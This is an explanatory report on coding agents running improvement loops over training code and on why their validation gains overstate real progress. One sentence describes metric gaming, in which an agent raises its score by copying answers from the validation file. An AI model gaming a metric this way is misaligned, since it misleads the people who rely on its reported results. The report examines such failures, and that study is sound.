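# Coding agents that edit, run and keep improvements to training code, and how they overfit the validation set

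## How does a coding agent improve training code by trial and error?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it open and edit files, run commands and read their output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. People now use such agents to improve training code, the script that turns data into a machine-learning model. The agent edits the script, runs it and reads a score for the resulting model. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise undoes it. The agent repeats this cycle, called an improvement loop, sometimes for hundreds of rounds with nobody watching. In one-shot generation, by contrast, the language model writes a complete program once, without running it and revising it based on the result.

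*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of Claude Code and Codex on a text-matching task, reduces the method to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file. It predicts that the method will spread because it is the cheapest way to get unattended engineering work from an agent. However, the metric is computed on one sample of data, so an edit can raise the score without improving the model on other data.

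### Training, validation and test data

The training script adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs fit the examples in a training set. A model can fit these examples well by memorising them, including their chance patterns and errors. Overfitting is a closer fit to the data at hand that does not carry over to new data of the same kind. To check for it, developers score the model on a separate validation set that it has not learned from.

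A validation set works well enough for judging one model. But when someone scores hundreds of scripts on the same validation set and picks the winner, that script can overfit the set, because the choice depends on the validation examples even though none of the models trained on them. To learn how good the winner is, developers need a held-out test set that influences neither the search nor the final choice. The difference between a script's validation score and its test score is its generalisation gap.

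In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype in which a doctor asks for an image-reading model in ordinary language and a coding agent develops it over 30 rounds. When a dataset had no validation set, they reserved 20% of the training data for one. They split the data by patient wherever they could identify patients, because having X-rays of the same person in both sets would leak information between them. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the agent had 86,524 images for training and validation, and no access to the 25,596 test images until the rounds were over.

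Zhao and colleagues also fixed the validation objective, the score used to decide which edits to keep, before the first round. Each task had one primary metric with a stated direction (higher or lower is better). The system logged other metrics but did not use them to choose edits. Without such a rule, an agent that tried enough edits could nearly always find some metric on which the latest one looked good. The agent itself writes the evaluation function during set-up, and must then leave it unchanged unless the user asks for a change. Zhao and colleagues argue that fixing the criterion makes comparisons between runs consistent and ensures that they reflect true improvements. It does make scores comparable, but it cannot ensure that the improvements are true, because a model can score better just by happening to suit the validation images.

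### The loop, step by step

The listing below follows the form popularized by Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository. Before the agent starts, someone chooses the validation objective, the files the agent may edit and the time limit for each run.

```
0. Run the original script. It is the first incumbent. Log its score.
1. Read the incumbent's code and the log of earlier attempts.
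2. Make one edit. The edited script is the candidate.
3. Run the candidate within the time limit.
4. If it crashes: read the error, repair the code, run it again.
   If a few repairs fail, or the run overshoots the limit:
       log the failure, restore the incumbent, go to 1.
5. Read the candidate's validation score.
6. If the candidate's score beats the incumbent's:
       the candidate becomes the incumbent    (keep)
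   else:
       restore the incumbent                  (discard)
7. Log the score, the verdict and a few words on the idea.
8. Go to 1, until the rounds run out or a human stops the loop.
```

Step 6 makes the process cumulative, because an edit that passes becomes a retained change and every later edit builds on it. A false improvement is a retained change that doesn't improve performance on new data. It also stays in the code, and it raises the score that the next candidate has to beat.

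In practice, the agent often has some discretion in step 6 over what it keeps, so two loops with the same metric can retain different changes. Zhao and colleagues report that their system kept only strict improvements and threw out ties, yet their instruction file also tells the agent to keep simpler code that performs equally well and to reject small gains that add a lot of complexity. Karpathy's instructions similarly ask the agent to use its judgment. An adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple computers reuses much of Karpathy's text, including the advice that a gain of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of "hacky code" but is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. The adaptation adds a rule that the agent may accept a slightly worse score if the edit makes training more than 25% faster.

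Everything that produces the score has to stay fixed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a set-up that fixes in advance which files the agent can edit, the metric, which outcomes count as failures and what feedback the evaluator returns. In one of its tasks, the training code cannot report its own running time, and the evaluator instead reads timings recorded by a separate script. The agent can usually change anything inside the editable files, from a single number to the whole design of the model.

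The weights of the language model that drives the agent do not change during this process, so the agent knows about earlier rounds only from text it reads. In autoresearch, git, the version-control system, stores the incumbent and the chain of retained changes behind it. A plain table, results.tsv, lists every attempt with its score, memory use, status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description. The agent keeps this table outside version control so that restoring the incumbent does not erase the record of a failed attempt. It also saves the output of each run to a file and reads only the lines it needs, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a related loop that searches for models people and machines can interpret, keeps a similar table and enters the scores of standard models before the first round to give the agent a baseline.

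Recording failures saves work. In *A-Train* (2026), a system that looks for ways to make training cheaper, the agent could have tried a failed patch again if the result had been lost. But each score in the log also contains a little information about the validation set. The agent reads these scores before writing its next edit, and the loop then tests that edit on the same data. This is called adaptive reuse, and it happens in every round of the listing above.

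### autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. It trains a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU), using a cut-down version of nanochat, his earlier project for training chat models cheaply.

- **prepare.py** downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into the chunks, or tokens, that the model reads) and contains the evaluation. Nobody edits it during a run.
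- **train.py** contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the training loop, about 630 lines in all. Only the agent edits it.
- **program.md** contains the instructions in plain English. Only the human edits it.

Karpathy's idea is that the researcher leaves the code alone and instead rewrites the agent's instructions, in program.md, until they yield faster progress. These instructions describe the loop, forbid new software packages and any change to the evaluation, and have the agent begin with an unmodified run as a baseline. They also forbid the agent to stop, since the human may be asleep. If it runs out of ideas, it is to "think harder", reread the files and combine earlier near-misses. The ban on editing prepare.py is also an instruction, and Karpathy's description of the repository mentions no technical lock on the file and no held-out test set.

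Every run gets exactly five minutes of training time, not counting start-up, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The fixed time also makes very different edits comparable, since a bigger model is kept only if it learns more in the same five minutes. Karpathy acknowledges that results from different types of GPU can't be compared. The loop also favors whichever model is best after five minutes on that machine. One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that an edit could speed up learning in the first five minutes but limit how good the model would get in a longer run, which the five-minute score wouldn't show.

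The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came, its surprise was −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of a half, ten bits for one in 1,024. Adding up the surprise over the validation text and dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives

val_bpb = (1/B) × Σᵢ −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

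where the tᵢ are the tokens and B is the number of bytes (an ordinary English letter takes one). Lower is better. A model that guessed blindly among the 256 possible values of each byte would score 8, and nanochat's larger models reach about 0.72 on their own validation text. Dividing by bytes matters because tokens vary in length. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an average per token would shift with the vocabulary even if the model were no better. The number of bytes in the text stays the same whatever the tokenizer does.

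Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces Karpathy's chart of an early run of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. The agent halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes between two adjustments of its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which fits more adjustments into the five minutes of training. It also added a short warm-up at the start of training and lengthened the slowdown at the end. It raised some learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and shortened the stretch of text that some layers look back over. The chart can show only that each kept change came with a lower val_bpb on the one validation text, though Tan's caption describes every one as having "helped".

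In the longer run that made the project famous, Karpathy left an agent working for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that it carried out about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, which cut a larger model's training time by 11% when Karpathy applied them to it. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a page of speed records, Karpathy credits the changes to "a private version of autoresearch", though people often describe the run as one of the public repository. The private version worked on a model with a depth setting of 12, whereas the public version starts from 8. The number of experiments also suggests a different setup. At twelve experiments an hour, two days allow 576, so 700 would have needed shorter runs, more than one GPU or many early crashes.

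The agent kept roughly one experiment in 35 in that run, compared with about one in six in the run of 83. Tan reports another run, on eight GPUs with the full nanochat code, in which the agent kept 29 of 276 experiments, or about one in ten. Improvements probably get scarcer as the code gets better, but we can't tell from these three ratios because the runs differed in model and hardware.

### Older forms of the idea

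Automated search for better training settings is much older than coding agents. Hyperparameter tuning tries combinations of the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and compares their validation scores. Neural architecture search does the same for the structure of the model. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) notes two weaknesses of these methods. An expert must first define the space of options, and the search tends towards brute force, which wastes computing time and risks overfitting the validation set.

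AIDE, whose first results date from April 2024, searches among programs instead. Jiang and colleagues define the task as an optimisation problem: find the script s, in the set S of all possible scripts, with the highest evaluator score h(s). A language model first drafts several different solutions. A fixed rule then determines whether to repair a script that crashed or improve the best one that works. Each improvement is a single "atomic" change, such as a different optimizer, so that any change in the score can be attributed to it. AIDE stores all the scripts in a tree and can branch from any of them, whereas autoresearch normally continues from the current best script. The language model receives a summary of past attempts and their scores instead of the full history.

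Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE beat 51% of human entrants on average across 16 prediction contests from the website Kaggle, compared with 35% for H2O, a conventional automated tuner. The comparison is rough because H2O had only ten minutes to search in each contest. AIDE's scripts split the data into training and validation sets themselves, whereas the later autoresearch keeps the evaluation in a file that the agent may not edit.

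As soon as autoresearch appeared, people argued about whether it was more than hyperparameter tuning. On Hacker News, one commenter called it a reinvention, and another said that Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses past results to guess which settings to try next, would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy, who had considered the name "autotune", called this short-sighted because the agent learns from one experiment to the next and can change the code in any way it likes. But he conceded that without more specific instructions it falls back on something like tuning. The list of changes from the run of 83 supports the critics, since most of them are new values for existing settings. In a later round, however, Karpathy told the agent to draw ideas from a related project, modded-nanogpt, and it wrote new components for the model, which a tuner working from a fixed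 list of settings could not have done. Some of these components helped.

Another participant in the thread asked Karpathy whether the gains were broadly useful or "just industrialized overfitting on a particular (model, dataset, hardware) tuple". Someone else replied that machine-learning researchers basically do the same thing.

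## What does repeated editing add over writing the code once?

A language model that writes a training script in one go gets no feedback on whether the script runs. The improvement loop adds four things: execution feedback (error messages, timings and a score), the chance to debug, a choice among several attempts, and retained changes that later edits build on. Any of these could explain the difference when a loop beats one-shot generation. To find out which ones matter, researchers compare the loop with methods that have only some of them.

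| Method | Runs the code | Repairs it after errors | Picks the best of several attempts | Builds on earlier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot generation | No | No | No | No |
| Best-of-many generation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent refinement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only within one short attempt |
| Improvement loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In best-of-many generation, the model writes many programs without seeing any of the others, and the one with the best score is kept. In independent refinement, the model revises a program for a few rounds, then starts a new one from the task description.

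### Running and repairing the code

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, compared several of these methods on ALE-Bench, 40 programming-contest problems with no known perfect answer. The programs do not train models, but the language model writes, tests and revises them much as it would a training script. After each test, it normally sees the status, score and running time of individual test cases, along with a few error messages. With this feedback, independent refinement fully repaired a partly failing program on the next try 52% of the time. When the researchers showed the model only the total score and the number of valid cases, the rate fell to 36%. The final scores also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Detailed feedback speeds up repairs, but a long enough run may make up for its absence.

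The best evidence on debugging training code comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research agent built at Meta. The agent was tested on 30 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark that turns past Kaggle contests into tasks for agents. It was scored by the percentile it would have reached among the human entrants, where 100 is first place. The full agent can inspect the data, run small experiments, read an error and fix it before it submits a candidate. In the comparison version, the model makes each edit in a single reply. The full agent led by 5.5 percentile points after 3 hours, 3.2 after 24 hours and 2.3 after 72 hours.

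The lead shrank because the single-reply version could also repair its code, though more slowly. The system included the output of a failed run in a later prompt. Each average has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the 72-hour lead could easily be due to chance.

Debugging can also use up attempts that would be better used to try a different design. *LLM4LLM* (2026), a study of code for graphics processors, compared ten independent attempts with ten rounds of feedback on 100 tasks. With feedback, all three language models produced working code for every task. But in several settings that code ran more slowly than the best of the independent attempts, because the model often kept patching its first working design instead of trying another.

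### Building on the best program

Repeated editing helps most when a program needs several improvements that are easy to recognise individually but unlikely to appear together in one attempt. Suppose a script needs four changes, each of which raises the score by itself, and each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of including any given change. Generating many separate scripts and keeping the best would take about 10⁴ = 10,000 attempts to get all four. A loop that looks for the changes one at a time and keeps each one it finds would take about 4 × 10 = 40. The difference is smaller on real tasks, because a capable model knows many standard improvements and includes them together in its first draft.

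*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) isolates the effect of accumulating edits by comparing two procedures that differ only in which program the model edits. In repeated sampling, the model proposes every edit to the original program. In Hill Sampling, it proposes 64 or 512 edits to the current program, and the best edited version replaces that program if it scores at least as well. Both procedures use the same number of model replies.

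The first task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. Hill Sampling also found the best solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although repeated sampling did well there on average. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers, Beck and colleagues found no significant difference. They could check every solution exactly, so a higher score always meant a better solution, which is not always true of a validation score.

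A request to edit a program has to include the program and often some history, so editing uses more tokens per reply than writing a program from scratch. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one proposal in an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as one independent program. To equalize tokens, they gave independent generation about six times as many attempts. Evolution's lead was then 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and search system. In the other three it was 23 to 28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute this larger lead to a long path of improvements, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. When the comparison ended, independent generation had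 nearly stopped improving but evolution had not, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gaps.

Xu and colleagues also held the number of tokens constant, at 600,000 per problem, or about four dollars:

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-many generation | 96 | 1,426 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, which starts most attempts from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

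Revising programs clearly beat writing more of them on this benchmark. Passing the best program from one attempt to the next did not clearly help. In a direct test it added 41 points, less than the roughly 47 needed to rule out chance. This test provides limited evidence against accumulation because each "independent" attempt also kept its own best program for up to six rounds, but it does suggest that short chains of edits can do as well as long ones. In one contest, passing on the best program did harm. FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs there, and in all nine, every attempt that started from the best program inherited one that failed every public test case.

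AIRA2 provides the strongest evidence that building on earlier attempts helps, and its tasks are much closer to the subject of this report. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the full system on eight GPUs, with all the agents drawing on one shared population of programs. They then ran eight agents that restarted after every submission with no memory of earlier attempts. These agents could still debug, and the system still picked their best program.

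| Average percentile after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The independent agents gained only 1.2 points in the last two days and ended close to the 63.5 that the evolutionary system reached on a single GPU. The contrast with Oved and colleagues' small margins may be due to the resources each attempt uses. Training a model in a Kaggle contest can take hours, so a wasted training run uses far more resources than a longer prompt does.

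The best number of edits to make in one run before starting another depends on the task and the system. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide about 800 proposed edits among separate runs on one scheduling task. One search system did best with 4 runs of 196 edits, and another with 36 runs of 22.

### Three search policies

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separates the search policy, which decides which program to edit next, from the operators, which do the editing. The operators draft a new program, debug a broken one, improve a working one or combine two programs. A memory operator selects which past results the model sees.

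Autoresearch uses greedy hill-climbing, which always edits the best program so far and keeps only candidates that beat it. This avoids using attempts on weaker programs, but it cannot accept a temporary drop in performance. If a new optimizer would help only with a different learning rate, autoresearch discards the optimizer before a later edit can retune the rate. AIDE is also greedy, because it normally tries to improve the best script in its tree.

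Tree search keeps weaker programs as branches and can return to them. Toledo and colleagues used a form called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start from the root of the tree and move down, at each level choosing the child with the highest value of the formula below.
2. On reaching a program with no children, generate several edited versions of it.
3. Debug the versions that crash, then score them.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree, updating the average score and number of visits for every ancestor.

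The formula is

value(v) = Q(v) + c × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where Q(v) is the average score in the branch that starts at child v, N(v) is the number of visits to that child, N(u) is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose that the search has visited the parent 20 times. One child has an average score of 0.80 after 15 visits, and another has 0.70 after 4. With c = 0.25, their values are 0.912 and 0.916, so the search goes to the weaker child because it knows less about it. With c = 0, it would choose the stronger one.

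Evolutionary search maintains a population of programs and draws parents from it at random, with better programs more likely to be drawn. In AIRA2 it works as follows:

1. Rank the programs by score, with rank 1 the best.
2. As soon as a GPU is free, draw a parent using the formula below.
3. Have an agent modify the parent or, 15% of the time, combine it with a second parent.
4. Score the result, add it to the population and go back to the first step, without waiting for the other GPUs.

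With N programs in the population, the probability of drawing program i, which has rank rᵢ, is

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors the best programs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set it to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. In a population of five, the weights are then 5⁵, 4⁵, 3⁵, 2⁵ and 1⁵, so the best program is chosen as the parent 71% of the time, the second 23%, the third 5%, and the last two less than 1% combined. At T = 1, the best would be chosen only 33% of the time. The draw also becomes more even as the population grows. With 50 programs and T = 0.2, the best one has an 11% chance.

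With ranks, a program that is ahead by 0.001 gets the same advantage as one that is ahead by 0.1, which is convenient when contests use different metrics. But a program with a lucky validation score also gets the full advantage of its rank.

### How much the search policy matters

Toledo and colleagues tested the policies on MLE-bench lite, a selection of 22 Kaggle contests, giving each agent 24 hours and one GPU and counting how often it would have won a medal. With AIDE's original operators, replacing the greedy policy with tree search or evolution made almost no difference. When they kept the greedy policy and rewrote the operators, the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. The new improvement prompt included only earlier edits of the same program, to encourage variety. The debugging prompt included the whole chain of earlier fixes, to stop the model from undoing and redoing the same repair.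 Other changes adjusted how complex the proposals should be and encouraged more reasoning.

Tree search with the new operators reached about 47%. The paper reports an overall improvement from 39.6% to 47.7%, so most of the gain came from better editing and little from a better search policy. Routine engineering made an even larger difference. AIDE with one particular language model won medals in 35.2% of attempts in an earlier evaluation, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran their own version in a new software environment.

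In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same language model, code editor and system for running experiments, to compare their policies more fairly. Each agent could run 100 experiments per task on 18 machine-learning research tasks, and the researchers repeated everything three times. They measured improvement over the original code on held-out test data, as a fraction of the metric's full range, and counted any decline as zero.

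| Agent | Search policy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy choice from a tree | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of attempts | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

The simplest agent nearly matched the most elaborate one. AIRA, from Toledo and colleagues' study, tied for last, although its tree search was the best policy in that study's tests. The shared editor may partly explain this, since Zou and colleagues acknowledge that removing an agent's own tools could make it look worse than it is.

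Zou and colleagues think the right policy depends on how often small edits help. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks with many available improvements and sixth out of seven on tasks where most edits fail. The researchers built the seventh agent to exploit this pattern. It searches greedily until progress stalls, then explores several branches, and it scored 0.208. This result is suggestive at best, because they designed the agent after studying results on the same 18 tasks they tested it on.

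*AGL-SKILL* (2026), which used coding agents to improve other AI agents, also found little benefit from a more complex setup. Plain coding agents beat the strongest published method on every benchmark. Adding helper agents, parallel copies of the code or a two-phase search lowered the score more often than it raised it.

### Agents and classical tuners

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on whether autoresearch is just expensive hyperparameter tuning. The study extracted 14 settings from autoresearch's training script and gave them to standard tuners. Each method had three runs and 24 hours of GPU time, enough for roughly 300 five-minute experiments. The original script scored about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better).

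| Method | What it could change | Best validation score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| TPE, a standard tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, a standard tuner | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

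TPE compares the settings of good and bad trials and proposes values that are more typical of the good ones. It performed about as well as the best code-editing agent. Their results differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs of the same method. The agent with Qwen, a smaller model, made almost no progress when it could change only the 14 settings, so its gains came from being able to edit the code. Researchers helped the tuners by choosing the range of values for each setting. The comparison also leaves out the time the language models spent generating their output.

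The best method, Centaur, combines the tuner CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings from a region that it shifts towards better results, and in 30% of trials the language model is given the tuner's state and can override its proposal. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models encode a lot of knowledge about training but are poor at tracking what a search has already established. Some language-model methods ran out of memory in about half of their trials, roughly as often as random guessing, even though the prompt listed the earlier failures. TPE ran out of memory in 11% of trials and the code-editing agent with Opus in 5%, so this weakness depends a good deal on the model.

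*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) used abstract numerical problems to remove most of the advantage of knowing about the subject. CMA-ES beat a plain language model on 37 of the 48 problems after 50 attempts, and on 39 after 100. By contrast, Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, attributes 94% of the variation in results during a large agent-run search to the choice of model architecture. Architecture therefore mattered on that task, but a random search over the same architectures could have produced a similar figure.

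### How experts and agents explore

An editing loop can make steady progress and still explore very little. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 430 records of people's work with 207 records of agents' work on the same seven Kaggle contests. One agent, Codex, follows a single line of edits, while the other, MLEvolve, maintains several branches of a search tree. Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model, and had 12 hours, whereas the people worked over weeks.

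The researchers counted an edit as a change of direction if it introduced a new underlying model, data representation, training objective or validation scheme. Such changes made up 25% of people's edits, 9% of Codex's and 58% of MLEvolve's. In the three edits after such a change, people had more gains than losses, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out, so changing direction more often was not enough by itself to improve results.

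The top human entrants also went back to ideas they had set aside. They did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of these returns scored better than the old version. Codex went back once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did, even though its tree kept the old branches. Codex was good at recovering from a drop in its score, but it did so by tuning what it already had. When it combined several models into one predictor, 78% of its edits only changed how much weight each model got. The best human entrants more often added a new model.

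Yan and colleagues then gave Codex about a thousand tokens of planning advice, repeated every half hour. The advice was to build a simple working version first, validate on several splits of the data, combine different models early and check regularly for getting stuck on one kind of edit. Results improved in five of the seven contests, and any change in the other two was within the noise. Reminders on the same schedule without the advice did not help, so the improvement came from the advice itself. The researchers judged each run by its best version on held-out data. This measure is generous because the agent would not have known which version that was.

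### The costs of a longer search

Each AIRA2 run on one contest used eight GPUs for 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours. In FML-bench, a run took about 30 hours and 0.9 to 2.3 million tokens on average, depending on the agent, and token use did not correlate with the result. More rounds don't guarantee progress either. *Φ-Bench* (2026) gave each language model 24 rounds to lower the validation bits per byte on one model-training task. Claude Opus 5 began well and kept improving, and Kimi K3 recovered quickly from a poor start, but GPT-5.6 Sol and several others went long stretches without improving.

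Each round of editing also scores the program on the validation set again. One-shot generation doesn't use the validation set until the program is finished. Best-of-many generation scores each program once, but the scores affect only which program is chosen, not how the model writes the others. In an improvement loop, they affect both. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final program by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by another 9 to 13 percentage points, so choosing by validation score lost a good deal of the improvement their agents had found.

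Repeated editing can quickly overfit a small validation set. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent developed a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had data from six models, and the researchers kept a seventh for testing. Over 34 candidates, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

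## Why does the best validation score overstate real progress?

A validation score is an estimate based on a sample. A model that would get 80% of all possible questions right might get 81% on one set of 2,000 questions and 79% on another, because the first set happens to contain more questions that suit it. If a developer chooses a model before seeing its score, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But an improvement loop keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because of luck.

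*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of false improvements. First, a loop that scores several candidates in one round and keeps the best tends to pick a lucky one. Second, the more rounds the loop runs, the more likely it is that at least one useless edit passes. The third cause is adaptive reuse, in which the candidates come to depend on the validation set. The first two would cause errors even if every round used new validation data, and standard statistical corrections deal with both by counting the tests. Those corrections require candidates designed without using the validation data, so they fail under adaptive reuse.

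A high validation score can also mislead for reasons other than luck. In metric gaming, the agent raises the score in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance with a script that copies the answers from the validation file. In other cases, the validation data differs from the data the model is used on, as when a developer validates an X-ray model on images from one hospital and doctors use it at another. A larger validation set reduces the effect of luck but fixes neither of these problems.

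### How often a useless edit passes

Suppose that the validation set has 2,000 items and that an edit changes whether the model is right on 10% of them. The edit is useless: on new data it corrects as many answers as it spoils. For each item, the change in the score is +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, which gives a variance of 0.1. The standard error of the measured gain is therefore

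√(0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

A loop that keeps any improvement in validation score accepts an edit that has no real effect just under half the time, since about 3% of comparisons end in an exact tie. Zanolini and Le (2026) tested this rule on training runs of a small model in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a study of how to pay people and agents who submit improvements to a shared program. In each of 20 comparisons, they ran the original code once and a version with only a variable renamed once. The rule accepted the renamed version 8 times.

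If the agent writes eight useless edits per round and keeps the best, the winner looks about 1 point better than the incumbent on average, because the largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean (1.42 × 0.7). The chance that at least one of the eight beats the incumbent is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or more than 99%. The best of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse.

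The eight errors are not independent, because the loop compares every candidate with the same incumbent. If the incumbent was unlucky on this validation set, all eight candidates look good. When the incumbent and the candidates are equally good and equally affected by luck, the incumbent scores highest only one time in nine, so the loop accepts a useless edit in 89% of rounds. The winner looks about 0.7 points better, instead of the 1 point expected if the errors were independent.

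Harmful edits pass less often, but those that pass have more inflated scores. In this example, an edit that lowers true accuracy by 0.7 points has about a 16% chance of scoring above the incumbent. When it does, its measured gain is on average about 1.1 points too high, so the log shows an average improvement of almost 0.4 points even though the model is 0.7 points worse.

A stricter rule reduces these errors in each round, but they still accumulate over many rounds. If a test accepts 5% of useless edits, the chance of accepting at least one is 64% after 20 useless edits and over 99% after 100.

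Real agents also write edits that help and edits that clearly hurt, so the share of false improvements among the retained changes can be well below what these calculations suggest. Sun and colleagues measured this share in a set-up close to the example. For 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a script that predicts forest types, with a validation set of 2,000 or 10,000 items. They then checked the retained changes on 50,000 held-out items. Under the worst rule they compared, 20.7% of the retained changes were false improvements.

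### Gains from a new random seed

Training also involves luck. A script usually sets the model's initial weights at random, based on a number called the random seed, so two runs of the same script with different seeds give slightly different models. One model may be better, even on new data, but the script has not improved. The model's advantage may vanish as soon as a later edit changes anything else about training.

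In an early autoresearch run, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. The last change it kept, according to Karpathy's chart, was switching the random seed from 42 to 137. A later overnight run built on those findings, but seed 137 did not help, and the benefit of a 5% warm-up at the start of training did not reproduce either. At least one of the 15 changes therefore did not improve the training method. The chart shows only one score per experiment, so we cannot tell from it how many of the other 14 also depended on luck.

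An agent that tries a new seed and keeps the better score is following its instructions. People have deliberately used the same method to get better scores. Zanolini and Le describe ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to optimize a circuit. The contest derives its 9,024 test inputs from the submitted circuit and a number that entrants can change without changing how the circuit works. Entrants tried many numbers in private until they found one that gave favorable inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 changed only this number.

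### Why adaptive reuse is worse than many fixed tests

Scoring many programs on one validation set is surprisingly safe if someone writes all the programs before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning contests, state the usual bound. For k fixed programs and n validation items, the probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

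2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 2,000 validation items, we can be 95% sure that a single program's score is within 3.0 points of its true value. For 100 programs, we can be 95% sure that all the scores are within 4.6 points, and for 1,000 programs, within 5.1. These margins are conservative, and they grow slowly because they are roughly proportional to √(log k / n), where k is the number of programs and n is the number of items.

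The bound counts the programs that the loop might test on this data, and in an adaptive search there are far more of these than the programs it actually tests. Suppose that an agent writes eight candidates per round and learns only which one, if any, the loop kept. After 100 rounds with 10 retained changes, Sun and colleagues' way of counting gives

C(100, 10) × 8¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²²

possible histories, where C(100, 10) is the number of ways to choose the 10 successful rounds. The agent could write a different program after each of these histories. Which history occurs depends on the validation set, so the set has helped to choose the program that the loop scores on it next. A correction for the 800 tests that took place misses nearly all of the possible ones.

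If the agent also sees the scores, and each of k earlier scores can take 100 values, there are 100ᵏ possible histories. The logarithm of 100ᵏ is proportional to k, so the guaranteed bound on the error grows roughly as √(k / n) instead of √(log k / n).

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data an analyst needs for fixed and adaptive questions. Estimating m quantities to within a tolerance τ takes about (log m)/τ² data points if the list is fixed in advance. If the analyst sees exact answers before choosing later questions, the number of data points has to grow in proportion to m, even with a single adaptive step.

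Their simplest example shows where the extra error comes from. An analyst has n items described by d random numbers, or features, each with a true average of zero. For each feature, the analyst asks whether its average in the sample is positive or negative. The analyst then adds the features together, flipping the sign of the negative ones, and scales the sum so that it varies as much as a single feature. The average of this combination in the sample is about

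√(2/π) × √(d/n).

With 500 features and 10,000 items, the estimated value is 0.18 standard deviations, although the true value is zero. For a combination fixed in advance, the standard error would be only 0.01. The estimate is so far off because the adaptive step adds up the chance errors from all 500 features, rather than including only the error from the luckiest one.

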